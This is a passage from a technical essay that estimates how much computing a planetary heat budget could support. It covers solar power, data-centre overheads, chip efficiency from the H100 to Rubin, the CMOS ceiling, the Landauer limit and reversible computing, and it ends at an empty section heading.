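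### Hall's argument

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, argues in Foresight Institute's *Cool energy* that ground-based solar power removes the heat problem almost entirely. By his figures, about 100,000 TW of sunlight reaches Earth, and the surface absorbs half of it as heat. The world was using 15 TW when he wrote. If all that power came from solar panels on the ground, energy use could grow more than 3,000-fold and "not change the energy balance a bit", because the sunlight powering the machines would have heated the ground anyway. He hoped that most heavy energy use would move into space before growth reached that point.

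His total for sunlight is too low. About 173,000 TW reaches the top of the atmosphere, and the surface absorbs roughly half of that, or 88,000 TW. The larger problem is that he counts all of this heat as usable power. Panels with 20% efficiency over the whole surface, oceans included, would deliver about 18,000 TW. That is 900 times present energy use, close to the factor of a thousand that Shulman, in *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations*, expects from solar power. Panels on land alone would deliver about 5,000 TW, or 250 times present use.

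The claim about the energy balance holds only if the panels reflect as much light as the ground they cover. *Re: Understanding nanotech* (1999), a mailing-list message with an earlier version of the argument, concludes that reflectivity is not very important because the surface reflects only 4% of incoming sunlight back to space, so painting the whole Earth black would change the energy budget by just 4%. But 4% of 173,000 TW is 6,900 TW, which is more than four times the largest standard budget and would cause about 11 °C of warming under the linear rule.

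Hall is right that a heat budget allows more electricity if the power is solar. A planet covered in panels would add at most 6,900 TW of heat for 18,000 TW of electricity, so *h* would be no more than 0.4. At that ratio, a 500 TW heat budget allows about 1,300 TW of electricity, or 65 times present energy use, and a 1,600 TW budget allows about 200 times present use. Both are far below 3,000 times.

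Operators could in principle restore the balance by making other surfaces brighter. To cancel the 75 W/m² from panels on bright sand, they would have to raise the reflectivity of an equal area of sand from 0.35 to 0.65. This would double the land the project needs, and they would have to keep dust off the brightened half.

### The computing share

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* shows the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. This is an average of 0.055 TW, or 0.3% of world energy use. Their present share says little about how much room a large budget would leave them, which depends on three deductions:

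*s* = (1 − *H*/*Q*) × (1 − *m*) / PUE

*H* is the heat from the rest of the economy, and *m* is the fraction of the remainder that goes into making chips, panels and batteries. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. The rest goes to cooling, fans, pumps and losses in power conversion.

**The rest of the economy** now produces about 20 TW of heat, 4% of a 500 TW budget. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each, roughly the American average today, would produce 100 TW, or 20%. A world with enough computers to approach the limit would probably be rich, and its people would also want energy for factories, transport and cooling, so 100 TW is a more sensible allowance than 20 TW.

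**Cooling and power conversion.** Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an industry-average PUE of 1.52, or 1.36 when sites are weighted by size. New large sites often report 1.3 or lower. At 1.3, about 77% of the electricity reaches the computing equipment.

PUE counts the servers and networking around AI chips as computing equipment, so it doesn't show the chips' share of the total. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts that share at 50% to 60% in the largest companies' data centres, somewhat above Epoch AI's estimate of 40%.

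Dividing by PUE is correct only when the energy efficiency figure leaves out cooling and power conversion, as the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J does. The whole-building figure, 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J, already includes those losses, so dividing it by PUE would count them twice.

The energy needed to make solar panels can be estimated roughly from their carbon emissions. Stern and colleagues cite 0.039 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour over the life of a panel, or 0.095 with battery storage. Electricity from the usual mix of fossil fuels emits 0.54. If factories ran on that mix, making the panels would take about 7% of the electricity they later deliver, or 18% with batteries. The estimate is rough because factories also burn fuel directly.

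Making chips probably takes a smaller fraction, because they use so much electricity while running. At 1,500 watts, an H100-equivalent uses about 66,000 kilowatt-hours in five years, so making it would have to take 6,600 kilowatt-hours to add a tenth to that. An allowance of 15% for making chips, panels and batteries together is a judgement. It would be too low during a rapid build-out, when factories use energy to make equipment that has barely started to run, but growth has to slow near a fixed heat limit.

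With a 500 TW budget, these values give 0.80 × 0.85 / 1.3, or 0.52.

| Heat budget | Share if the rest of the economy stays at 20 TW | Share if it grows to 100 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 50 TW | 0.39 | none |
| 500 TW | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 1,600 TW | 0.65 | 0.61 |

One half is a good working value for computing's share of the two larger heat budgets, when used with the efficiency of the computing equipment alone, 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. With the efficiency of the whole building, the equivalent share is about two thirds, and the two methods give results that agree to within about 10%. If the rest of the economy grew to 200 TW, computing's share of a 500 TW budget would fall to 0.39, a small change compared with the factor of 32 between the smallest and largest budgets.

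For the 50 TW budget, a computing share of one half is too high. Even at today's energy use, the share is only about 0.4, and it falls to zero once the rest of the economy grows to two and a half times its present size.

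## Operations per joule: today's chips and the ceilings for conventional logic

Computers using half of a 500 TW budget would draw 250 TW. How much they could compute with that power depends on their energy efficiency, *η*. The figure used so far, 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, is for the H100, which dates from 2022. Newer chips are several times more efficient, and physics allows efficiencies far higher than theirs.

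### The efficiency of a current chip

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. Nvidia lists its speed as 17.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. The company first announced a power rating of 1.8 kW, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says, based on an unofficial source, that the rating has increased to 2.3 kW. At 2.3 kW, the chip alone performs 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

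The equipment around the chip also uses power. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has a maximum rated power of 227 kW, according to Nvidia, or about 3,150 watts per chip. Epoch AI estimates that networking and other equipment outside the servers adds 14%, and that cooling and power conversion add another 40% when a data centre runs at its peak. With all the computing equipment included, the total is 3,600 watts per chip and the efficiency falls to 4.9 × 10¹² FLOP/J. For the whole building, the total is 5,000 watts per chip and the efficiency is 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

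Nvidia also publishes figures for a complete 100 MW site with 40,000 chips and 700 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP). That works out to 7 × 10¹² FLOP/J, twice the whole-building value above. But the 700 exaFLOP/s is the rated speed of one chip multiplied by 40,000, and 100 MW provides only 2,500 watts per chip, including cooling. The racks alone can draw 3,150 watts per chip, so the site would exceed its supply if every chip ran at full power. Because chips rarely all need maximum power at once, Nvidia's design uses software to move power to those that need it, which fits up to 40% more chips into a site. The whole-building value is safer for a heat budget, though it may be a little pessimistic, because it uses the racks' rated power, a planning limit that is often higher than actual use.

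### Precision

Rubin's rated speed is 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits more than quadruples the speed, rather than doubling it as usual. This is probably because Nvidia has given low-precision work its own circuits, which ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes.

Nvidia advertises a still higher speed of 50 petaFLOP/s for running models at 4 bits. This is a "sparse" rating, which by the usual convention includes the calculations the chip skips because they involve values close to zero. The same chip's rated efficiency is 12.5 times higher at sparse 4-bit than at 16-bit, so a published estimate that uses the largest number on the specification sheet can be ten times too high for work that needs 16 bits.

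The gains in practice can be much smaller than the ratings suggest. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3 models on the B200 and B300, two chips from the generation before Rubin. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers sped up the smaller model by 19% on one B300 system and by 7% on another. On a B200, the larger model ran about 35% faster with 8-bit numbers than with one 16-bit format, but no faster than with another. The two 16-bit formats have the same rated speed, and software caused the difference between them.

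### Work actually done

Model FLOPs utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that a training run uses for calculations the model needs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on B300 chips that reached 21% in steady operation at 16-bit precision, or 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports similar results for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Each H100 performed 368 teraFLOP/s of useful work (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP), or 19% of its rated 8-bit speed. Each GB200 reached 1,048 teraFLOP/s (21%) and each GB300 reached 1,233 (about 25%). DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token, or word fragment, so the chips have to move more data per calculation than they would for a model that uses all of it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a higher range of 45%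 to 55% for clusters of AI chips. The 65% that Epoch AI found applies only when calculation is the bottleneck.

A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data still uses a lot of power, so its power use falls less than its useful work does. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the power of several kinds of AI chip running language models in *The xPU-athalon*. Nvidia's chips drew 45% to 60% of their maximum power while generating text token by token, a task limited by memory speed. AMD's MI300 and the chips from Cerebras and SambaNova, two makers of specialised AI hardware, drew 75% to 100%.

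If Rubin reached 20% of its rated 8-bit speed while the building drew full power, it would perform 0.7 × 10¹² useful FLOP/J. The real value would be somewhat higher because the chips would draw less than their maximum power.

| Power included | Watts per Rubin chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit, without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| All computing equipment | 3,600 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
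| Whole building | 5,000 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Whole building, at 20% of rated speed | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

*Efficiency in trillions of FLOP per joule.*

The sparse 4-bit rating for the chip alone would be 22 trillion FLOP/J, about 140 times the smallest value in the table, though all these figures describe the same hardware.

Chatbots perform even fewer operations per joule. Ostrovsky puts a typical reply at roughly 10¹⁴ operations and 2,160 joules, which is 4.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J, or one seventy-fifth of Rubin's rated 8-bit efficiency for a whole building. Part of the gap arises because the energy figure includes a share of the energy the company used to develop the model. The rest comes from older chips, low utilisation and the power drawn by idle servers.

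For a heat budget, the relevant figure for new hardware is the rated efficiency of the whole building at 8 bits, 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/J. The figure for the stock of chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

### The yearly improvement

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. As of late 2026, Epoch AI's overview of AI energy use still gives roughly 40% a year. *Bit operations*, a blog post on the efficiency of the world's fastest supercomputers, finds a thousandfold gain over twenty years, or 41% a year.

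Other measurements show slower growth. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that, a growth rate of 29% a year. Studies of AI chips at 32-bit precision also find a doubling time of about 2.7 years.

A comparison of the H100 with Rubin, four years apart, explains part of the spread:

| Comparison | Gain over four years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
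| 16-bit, chip alone | 1.2× | 5% |
| 8-bit, chip alone | 2.7× | 28% |
| 8-bit, all computing equipment | 3.6× | 37% |
| H100 at 8 bits, Rubin at 4 bits, chip alone | 5.4× | 52% |

At 16 bits there was hardly any progress. The specifications in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) give the B100, an earlier Blackwell chip, 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, more than Rubin's 1.7 × 10¹². Nvidia has chosen to devote its transistors to low precision, so the 16-bit trend understates what chipmakers could do. The 52% figure overstates it, because chips can go from 8 to 4 bits only once. A 4-bit number can take at most sixteen values, so there is little room to reduce precision further.

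Useful work per joule has improved at a similar pace to the 8-bit ratings. Training speed for DeepSeek-V3 per watt of rated chip power rose about 1.7-fold from the H100 to the GB200, assuming a rating of 1,200 watts for the GB200.

Energy per task is falling much faster than energy per operation. Nvidia expects Rubin to produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, although its 8-bit efficiency is only about 1.8 times as high. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the decline in power per AI task as faster than any efficiency gain in the history of energy. These gains come from better chips, faster memory, lower precision and improved software. They include both more operations per joule and more work per operation, so multiplying them by a gain in FLOP/J would count part of the progress twice.

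### The ceiling for CMOS

Almost all chips today use CMOS, a technology that builds logic gates from complementary pairs of transistors and represents bits as high or low voltages.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient this kind of chip could ever be. They added up the two main energy costs of an operation:

*E* = *n e* + *w c ℓ V*²

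In the first term, *n* is the number of transistors that switch and *e* is the energy each one releases. The second term is the energy for charging wires, where *w* is the number of wires, *c* their capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), *ℓ* their average length and *V* the voltage. The efficiency is 1/*E*.

| Input | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, *e* | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
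| Switches per operation, *n* | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wires charged per operation, *w* | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre, *c* | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m |
| Wire length, *ℓ* | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage, *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

Ho and colleagues base their estimate of the energy per switch on the Landauer limit. A transistor that stored a bit with so little energy would lose it to random thermal motion, so they allow ten to a hundred times more for reliability, and widen the range further to cover earlier estimates.

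The number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which take 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, since designers can often save some by optimising the whole circuit. Only about a tenth of the transistors on a typical chip switch in each cycle, which gives the minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that every transistor switches in each cycle and that there are ten times as many, to allow for the control logic around the multiplier. The H100's transistor count is consistent with this tenfold overhead. If a third of its 80 billion transistors serve 16-bit calculations, it has about 49,000 for each operation it performs per cycle, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

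The wires offer less room for improvement. Their capacitance per metre has stayed near the top of the range for well over a decade, and materials that would lower it tend to be too brittle for manufacturing. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink, but in the industry's roadmap the spacing between gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

Lowering the voltage would help most, because switching energy depends on its square. Chips now run at about 0.7 V. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 V, but at such low voltages the "off" state leaks almost as much current as the "on" state carries. In one analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, efficiency peaks at about 0.2 V, while according to another, practical chips need at least 0.5 V.

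At the midpoints, each FLOP takes 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for switching and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for charging the wires, which gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. If the voltage could not go below 0.5 V, efficiency would drop to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4 bits, obtained by repeatedly drawing random values from all the input ranges. It is lower than the result at the midpoints because the term that uses more energy dominates in each draw. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is roughly 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. The paper prints the best case for the wires as 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The simulation uses the inputs, so the misprint should not affect the central estimate.

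The paper converts its 4-bit ceiling to 16 bits for comparison with the H100. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so quadrupling the number of bits takes about 16 times as many gates. Dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² and the source of the widely quoted 200-fold headroom. At 8 bits, the same rule gives a ceiling of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The rule sets the ceiling slightly too low at higher precision, because the energy for moving a number grows only in proportion to its length.

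### Headroom since 2023

At 8 bits, the ceiling is about 415 times the H100's efficiency and about 155 times Rubin's, so chipmakers have narrowed the gap by a factor of 2.7. Rubin's remaining gap is a factor of about 170 at 16 bits and 310 at 4 bits. These multiples differ because the ratings of real chips don't follow the quadratic rule. Moving to 4 bits brings existing chips closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise it, since the model already assumes 4-bit operations.

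At 28% to 40% a year, a further 155-fold improvement would take 15 to 20 years. Progress will probably slow before then if gate spacing and wire capacitance change as little as the roadmap projects.

The model's largest omission is memory. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. By their figures for present hardware, reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, while a 16-bit operation takes 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. At the estimated ceiling, an operation would take only 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so reading one bit from today's memory would use as much energy as more than 20,000 operations. Language models read large amounts of data for each token they generate. Chips running them will stay far below the ceiling unless memory also becomes thousands of times more efficient or sits so close to the arithmetic circuits that almost no wiring is needed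 between them.

Leakage is a small problem with fin-shaped transistors, which would leak about 0.01 watts on a chip the size of the H100. The older design they replaced would leak 520 watts.

The ceiling is also for the chip alone. If the rest of the building kept using slightly more power than the chips, as it does with Rubin, the ceiling for the whole building at 8 bits would be about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J.

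### The Landauer limit

A more basic limit applies to any hardware that erases information. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a system and its surroundings cannot decrease.

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, and the bit's entropy falls to zero. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. A quantity of heat *q* adds *q*/*T* to the entropy of surroundings at temperature *T*, so the least heat is

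*q* = *kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at 300 K. One joule therefore pays for at most 1/(2.87 × 10⁻²¹), or 3.5 × 10²⁰, bit erasures.

Single bits have come close to this limit in the laboratory. In 2016, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues flipped a nanomagnetic bit with 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the minimum. Reaching the limit exactly would take infinitely long because, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains, the bit would have to stay in equilibrium with its surroundings throughout the erasure.

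The gates in present chips are much further from the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues list 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules to switch one gate, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* puts the typical gap at a factor of 10⁵, and *Photons = Tokens* puts it at 10³ to 10⁶.

### Why refrigeration does not help

According to the formula, halving the temperature halves the heat released by erasing a bit. At 3 K, that heat is 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules, a hundredth of the value at 300 K.

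But that heat still has to reach the surroundings, which are at about 300 K, and heat does not flow from cold to hot by itself. Carnot's theorem gives the least work a refrigerator needs to move heat *q* from temperature *T*c to a higher temperature *T*h:

*W* = *q* (*T*h/*T*c − 1)

At 3 K, the refrigerator needs at least 99 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, and all of that work also becomes heat. With that minimum work, the total heat released outdoors is *q* + *W* = *q T*h/*T*c. Since *q* is *kT*c ln 2, the total is *kT*h ln 2, the same as erasing the bit at 300 K would release. Real refrigerators need several times the Carnot minimum, so a computer running at the Landauer limit at 3 K would warm the planet more than one running at the limit at 300 K.

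Cooling could still help chips that operate far above the Landauer limit. A colder transistor switches off more sharply and can use a lower voltage, which might save more energy than the refrigerator uses. That would bring CMOS closer to the limit without lowering the limit.

### Erasures per operation

Converting 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule into FLOP/J requires knowing how many bits an operation erases. The best-known estimate, from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), is ten bits for an 8-bit operation. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least eight bits, and Forethought adds two for the intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, 6.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's 2025 figure of 10¹³. However, the 2025 figure is close to the 4-bit rating of a GB200, while the ceiling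 is for 8-bit operations. At 8 bits, the GB200 alone performs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

Ten erasures is a plausible minimum for the whole operation, but an ordinary multiplier erases many more. It uses a large number of gates, most of which take two bits and produce one, and the next calculation overwrites every intermediate result.

Ho and colleagues describe a 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. A full adder has five gates and a half adder has two, so the circuit has 16 + 40 + 8 = 64 gates. The same layout for 8-bit numbers needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, or 320 gates. If each gate erases about one bit per operation, the ceiling is 3.5 × 10²⁰/320, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, about one-thirtieth of Forethought's.

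The count is approximate. An 8-bit floating-point number uses some of its bits for the exponent, which makes the multiplier smaller, but other circuits must add the exponents and keep a running total. Some gates also keep the same output from one operation to the next and release almost no heat. A range of 100 to 300 erasures per operation seems reasonable, which corresponds to roughly 1 to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

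In principle, a circuit could avoid most of these erasures. The two input numbers determine all the intermediate bits, so the hardware could clear those bits by running the calculation backwards instead of erasing them. But that would be reversible computing, and Forethought presents its figure as the limit for irreversible computing.

Conventional logic is unlikely to approach even 10¹⁸ FLOP/J. If control circuits multiply the number of erasures by ten, and each erasure releases ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum to keep bits reliable, the ceiling falls to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. The CMOS model gives about the same ceiling.

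| 8-bit operations, chip alone | FLOP/J | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, rated | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1 |
| CMOS ceiling, one standard deviation below centre | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |
| CMOS ceiling, central estimate | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 155 |
| CMOS ceiling, one standard deviation above centre | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ | 770 |
| Landauer limit, 320 erasures per operation | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 140,000 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 million |

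*Photons = Tokens* reports a far larger gap: current AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. This ratio is per token, with all of the roughly 10¹² operations needed to produce each token counted as waste. Better hardware could close only the part of the gap that comes from the energy of each operation. Closing the rest would require producing the same text with almost no calculation.

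### Specialised, analogue and optical hardware

Several companies sell digital AI chips with a different layout from Nvidia's. Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, which shortens the distance data travels. Golden and colleagues calculate from the specifications that it needs 0.54 times the power of H100s with the same total speed, and that AMD's MI300 needs 0.81 times. These savings are smaller than the gain from one or two generations of ordinary chips, and low utilisation can cancel them. They found that the Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi systems use 10% to 60% more power when idle than chips from Nvidia and AMD. All of this hardware is CMOS, so the same ceiling applies.

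Analogue chips multiply and add without most of the gates that digital chips use. They can store a number as an electrical conductance, so that applying a voltage produces a current equal to the product of the two. Currents that flow into the same wire then add up. However, converting between digital numbers and voltages takes extra energy, and when the noise is thermal, each extra bit of precision roughly quadruples the energy needed. The low precision of current language models therefore suits analogue hardware well, but the limit on its efficiency cannot be calculated from the number of gates in a digital multiplier. The results are still written to digital memory, which erases bits when it overwrites them.

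Optical processors multiply numbers using light. In 2025 the company Lightmatter demonstrated one that ran standard image and language models. It performed a measured 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 × 10¹² per joule, which is less efficient than an H100 at the same precision.

The larger numbers are projections. Microsoft researchers built a small analogue optical computer in 2025 and estimated that a full-sized version could perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per joule, more than a hundred times as many as the best chips of the time. The prototype handled only a few hundred weights at once, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions, so the estimate depends on scaling up every component without losing efficiency. Even at that efficiency, the machine would be below the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling.

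Thermodynamic computers use the noise that other hardware has to suppress. They are designed so that the random fluctuations of their components settle into a pattern that encodes the answer. This suits tasks that need random samples, such as generating images. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, from the start-up Normal Computing, analyses the limits of the approach in theory. It combines energy, time and the chance of an unsatisfactory answer into one measure, since a machine can save energy by running more slowly or accepting more errors. A claim about energy use therefore means little without the corresponding speed and accuracy.

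Extropic, another start-up, estimated in 2025 that its design could match a conventional AI chip on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate comes from a model of the hardware, and the task is far smaller than the workloads companies build data centres to run. A saving that large on language models would far exceed the 155-fold improvement left in CMOS. But running those models consists mostly of exact multiplications and additions, and Extropic's hardware, which produces random samples, has no obvious advantage at them.

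## Reversible computing and the limits that remain

The Landauer limit sets a minimum heat for erasing a bit, but no minimum for computing without erasing one. Reversible computers avoid erasing bits by performing only steps that can be undone. They have no fixed ceiling on operations per joule, but they still produce heat, and the amount depends on how fast they run.

### Computing without erasing

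An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10, so the output doesn't always determine the inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) measures this loss of information as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. For an AND gate, that is log₂(4/2), or one bit.

A Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The eight possible inputs lead to eight different outputs, so the information loss is log₂(8/8), or zero. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits.

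Longer calculations leave intermediate results behind, and a reversible computer has to clear them without erasing them. Suppose a bit *y* should become 1 only if *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. The circuit uses one bit of workspace, *w*:

| Step | *a* | *b* | *c* | *w* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip *w* if *a* and *b* are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip *y* if *w* and *c* are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
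| Flip *w* if *a* and *b* are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last step repeats the first, which undoes it and returns the workspace to 0 for reuse. Two ordinary AND gates would get the same answer in two steps but would erase about two bits.

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done reversibly. The computer runs forward, copies the answer onto blank bits, which erases nothing, and then runs backward until only the inputs and the answer remain. After adding 3 and 5, a conventional computer typically discards both numbers and keeps the 8. A reversible computer has to keep at least one of them as well, so that it can recover the other by subtraction.

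### The cost in memory and steps

The simplest version of Bennett's method doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to record everything the forward run would have erased. If a chip as fast as an H100 kept one bit for each of the 320 gates in an 8-bit multiplier every time it multiplied, it would fill about 80 petabytes every second.

A reversible computer can use less memory by taking more steps. For example, a calculation might have a million steps, each of which would erase one bit on an ordinary computer, and run on a machine whose whole state fits in 100 bits. Running it forward and back once takes two million steps and a record of a million bits. Alternatively, the computer can divide the work into 1,000 blocks. It runs each block forward, saves the state it has reached, and runs the block backward to clear the record. After the last block, it clears the saved states in reverse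 order, again running each block forward and back. This takes about four million steps but only about 100,000 bits of memory.

Demaine and colleagues think the general methods for making any program reversible take too much time or memory. Some can square the memory required, and others can increase the running time exponentially. Storing a record of each step also avoids erasure only until memory runs out. Algorithms designed to be fully or partly reversible can do much better. A standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network erases a number of bits proportional to *V*³ log *V*, where *V* is the number of points. A partly reversible version reduces this to *V*² log *V*, while time and memory grow by at most a constant factor.

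Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in running a language model, also suits reversible hardware. To add *a* × *b* to a running total, the hardware computes the product in blank workspace, adds it to the total, and runs the multiplier backward to clear the workspace. The addition is reversible because subtraction undoes it.

Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of 8-bit integers takes 2 × 10¹² operations and leaves 10⁸ totals. If each total has 32 bits and the computer eventually erases them all, it erases 0.0016 bits per operation. The Landauer limit then allows about 2 × 10²³ operations per joule, 200,000 times the figure for an ordinary multiplier. Using larger matrices, or undoing the totals instead of erasing them, would raise this figure further. The Landauer limit therefore caps operations per joule only for a given number of bits erased per operation, and that number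 has no fixed minimum.

### Heat from running at finite speed

A conventional circuit charges and discharges each wire abruptly, which turns all the energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, then lowers it just as gradually so that the charge flows back to the power supply. If each ramp takes a time *t*, much longer than the wire's natural charging time *τ*, it releases about 2*τ*/*t* times as much heat as a sudden change would.

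Doubling the ramp time therefore halves the heat per step. The chip also performs half as many steps per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips do the original amount of work with half the power. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones, describes the tradeoff between speed and energy as roughly one for one. It recommends adiabatic circuits for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

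The charge can flow back only if the circuit undoes the step that put it there. Otherwise, as *RENESIS* points out, the circuit loses the full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer minimum. Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before chips get near the Landauer limit, but each remaining erasure still loses the full switching energy. At 10⁻¹⁶ joules per erased bit, the low end for present gates, the ceiling in the matrix example drops from 2 × 10²³ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

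In theory, a machine could avoid the trade-off between speed and heat by coasting without friction. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of billiard balls that collide on a frictionless table. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) cites Bennett's calculation that the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting their paths would produce heat.

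### Errors, leakage and new data

Errors are random, so a computer can't remove them by running backward. It has to find and correct them, which leaves a record of what went wrong, and erasing that record releases heat. If each gate has a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the record averages about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per gate per step, and erasing that much releases at least 6 × 10⁻²⁶ joules.

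That is very little, but it can increase as the machine slows down. If errors occur at a constant rate per second, a slower machine accumulates more of them per operation. Leakage has the same effect, because transistors leak current for as long as they are switched on. The heat per operation is then

*E* = *av* + *b*/*v*

where *v* is the speed as a fraction of full speed, *a* is the switching heat per operation at full speed, and *b* is the heat per operation from leakage and errors at full speed. The total is lowest at *v* = √(*b*/*a*), where the two terms are equal. Running any slower wastes energy.

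Suppose a reversible chip the size of an H100 used 700 watts at full speed and leaked 0.01 watts, which is the estimate by Ho and colleagues for fin-shaped transistors. It would be most efficient at about 1/260 of full speed, where it would perform about 130 times as many operations per joule as at full speed. With 1 watt of leakage, the maximum gain would be 13-fold. Each design therefore has a maximum gain, which better transistors can raise.

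Input and output also involve erasure, since new data has to overwrite old data somewhere. For a chatbot, this adds little heat. A reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, so even 10,000 bits of text amount to one bit per ten billion operations. The equipment around the chips adds much more. A Rubin chip and its share of the computing equipment use 3,600 watts, of which 1,300 go to the equipment around the chip, so eliminating all the chip's own heat would improve efficiency less than threefold.

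New memory starts in an unknown state, and clearing it takes at least the Landauer minimum energy per bit. *Energy requirements of the singularity* lists this and error correction as the two ways the limit still affects reversible computers. The energy needed is tiny if the machine clears its memory once and then reuses it. A machine that kept filling new memory instead of undoing its steps would save no energy, because clearing each new bit takes as much as erasing an old one.

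### How computing grows with size

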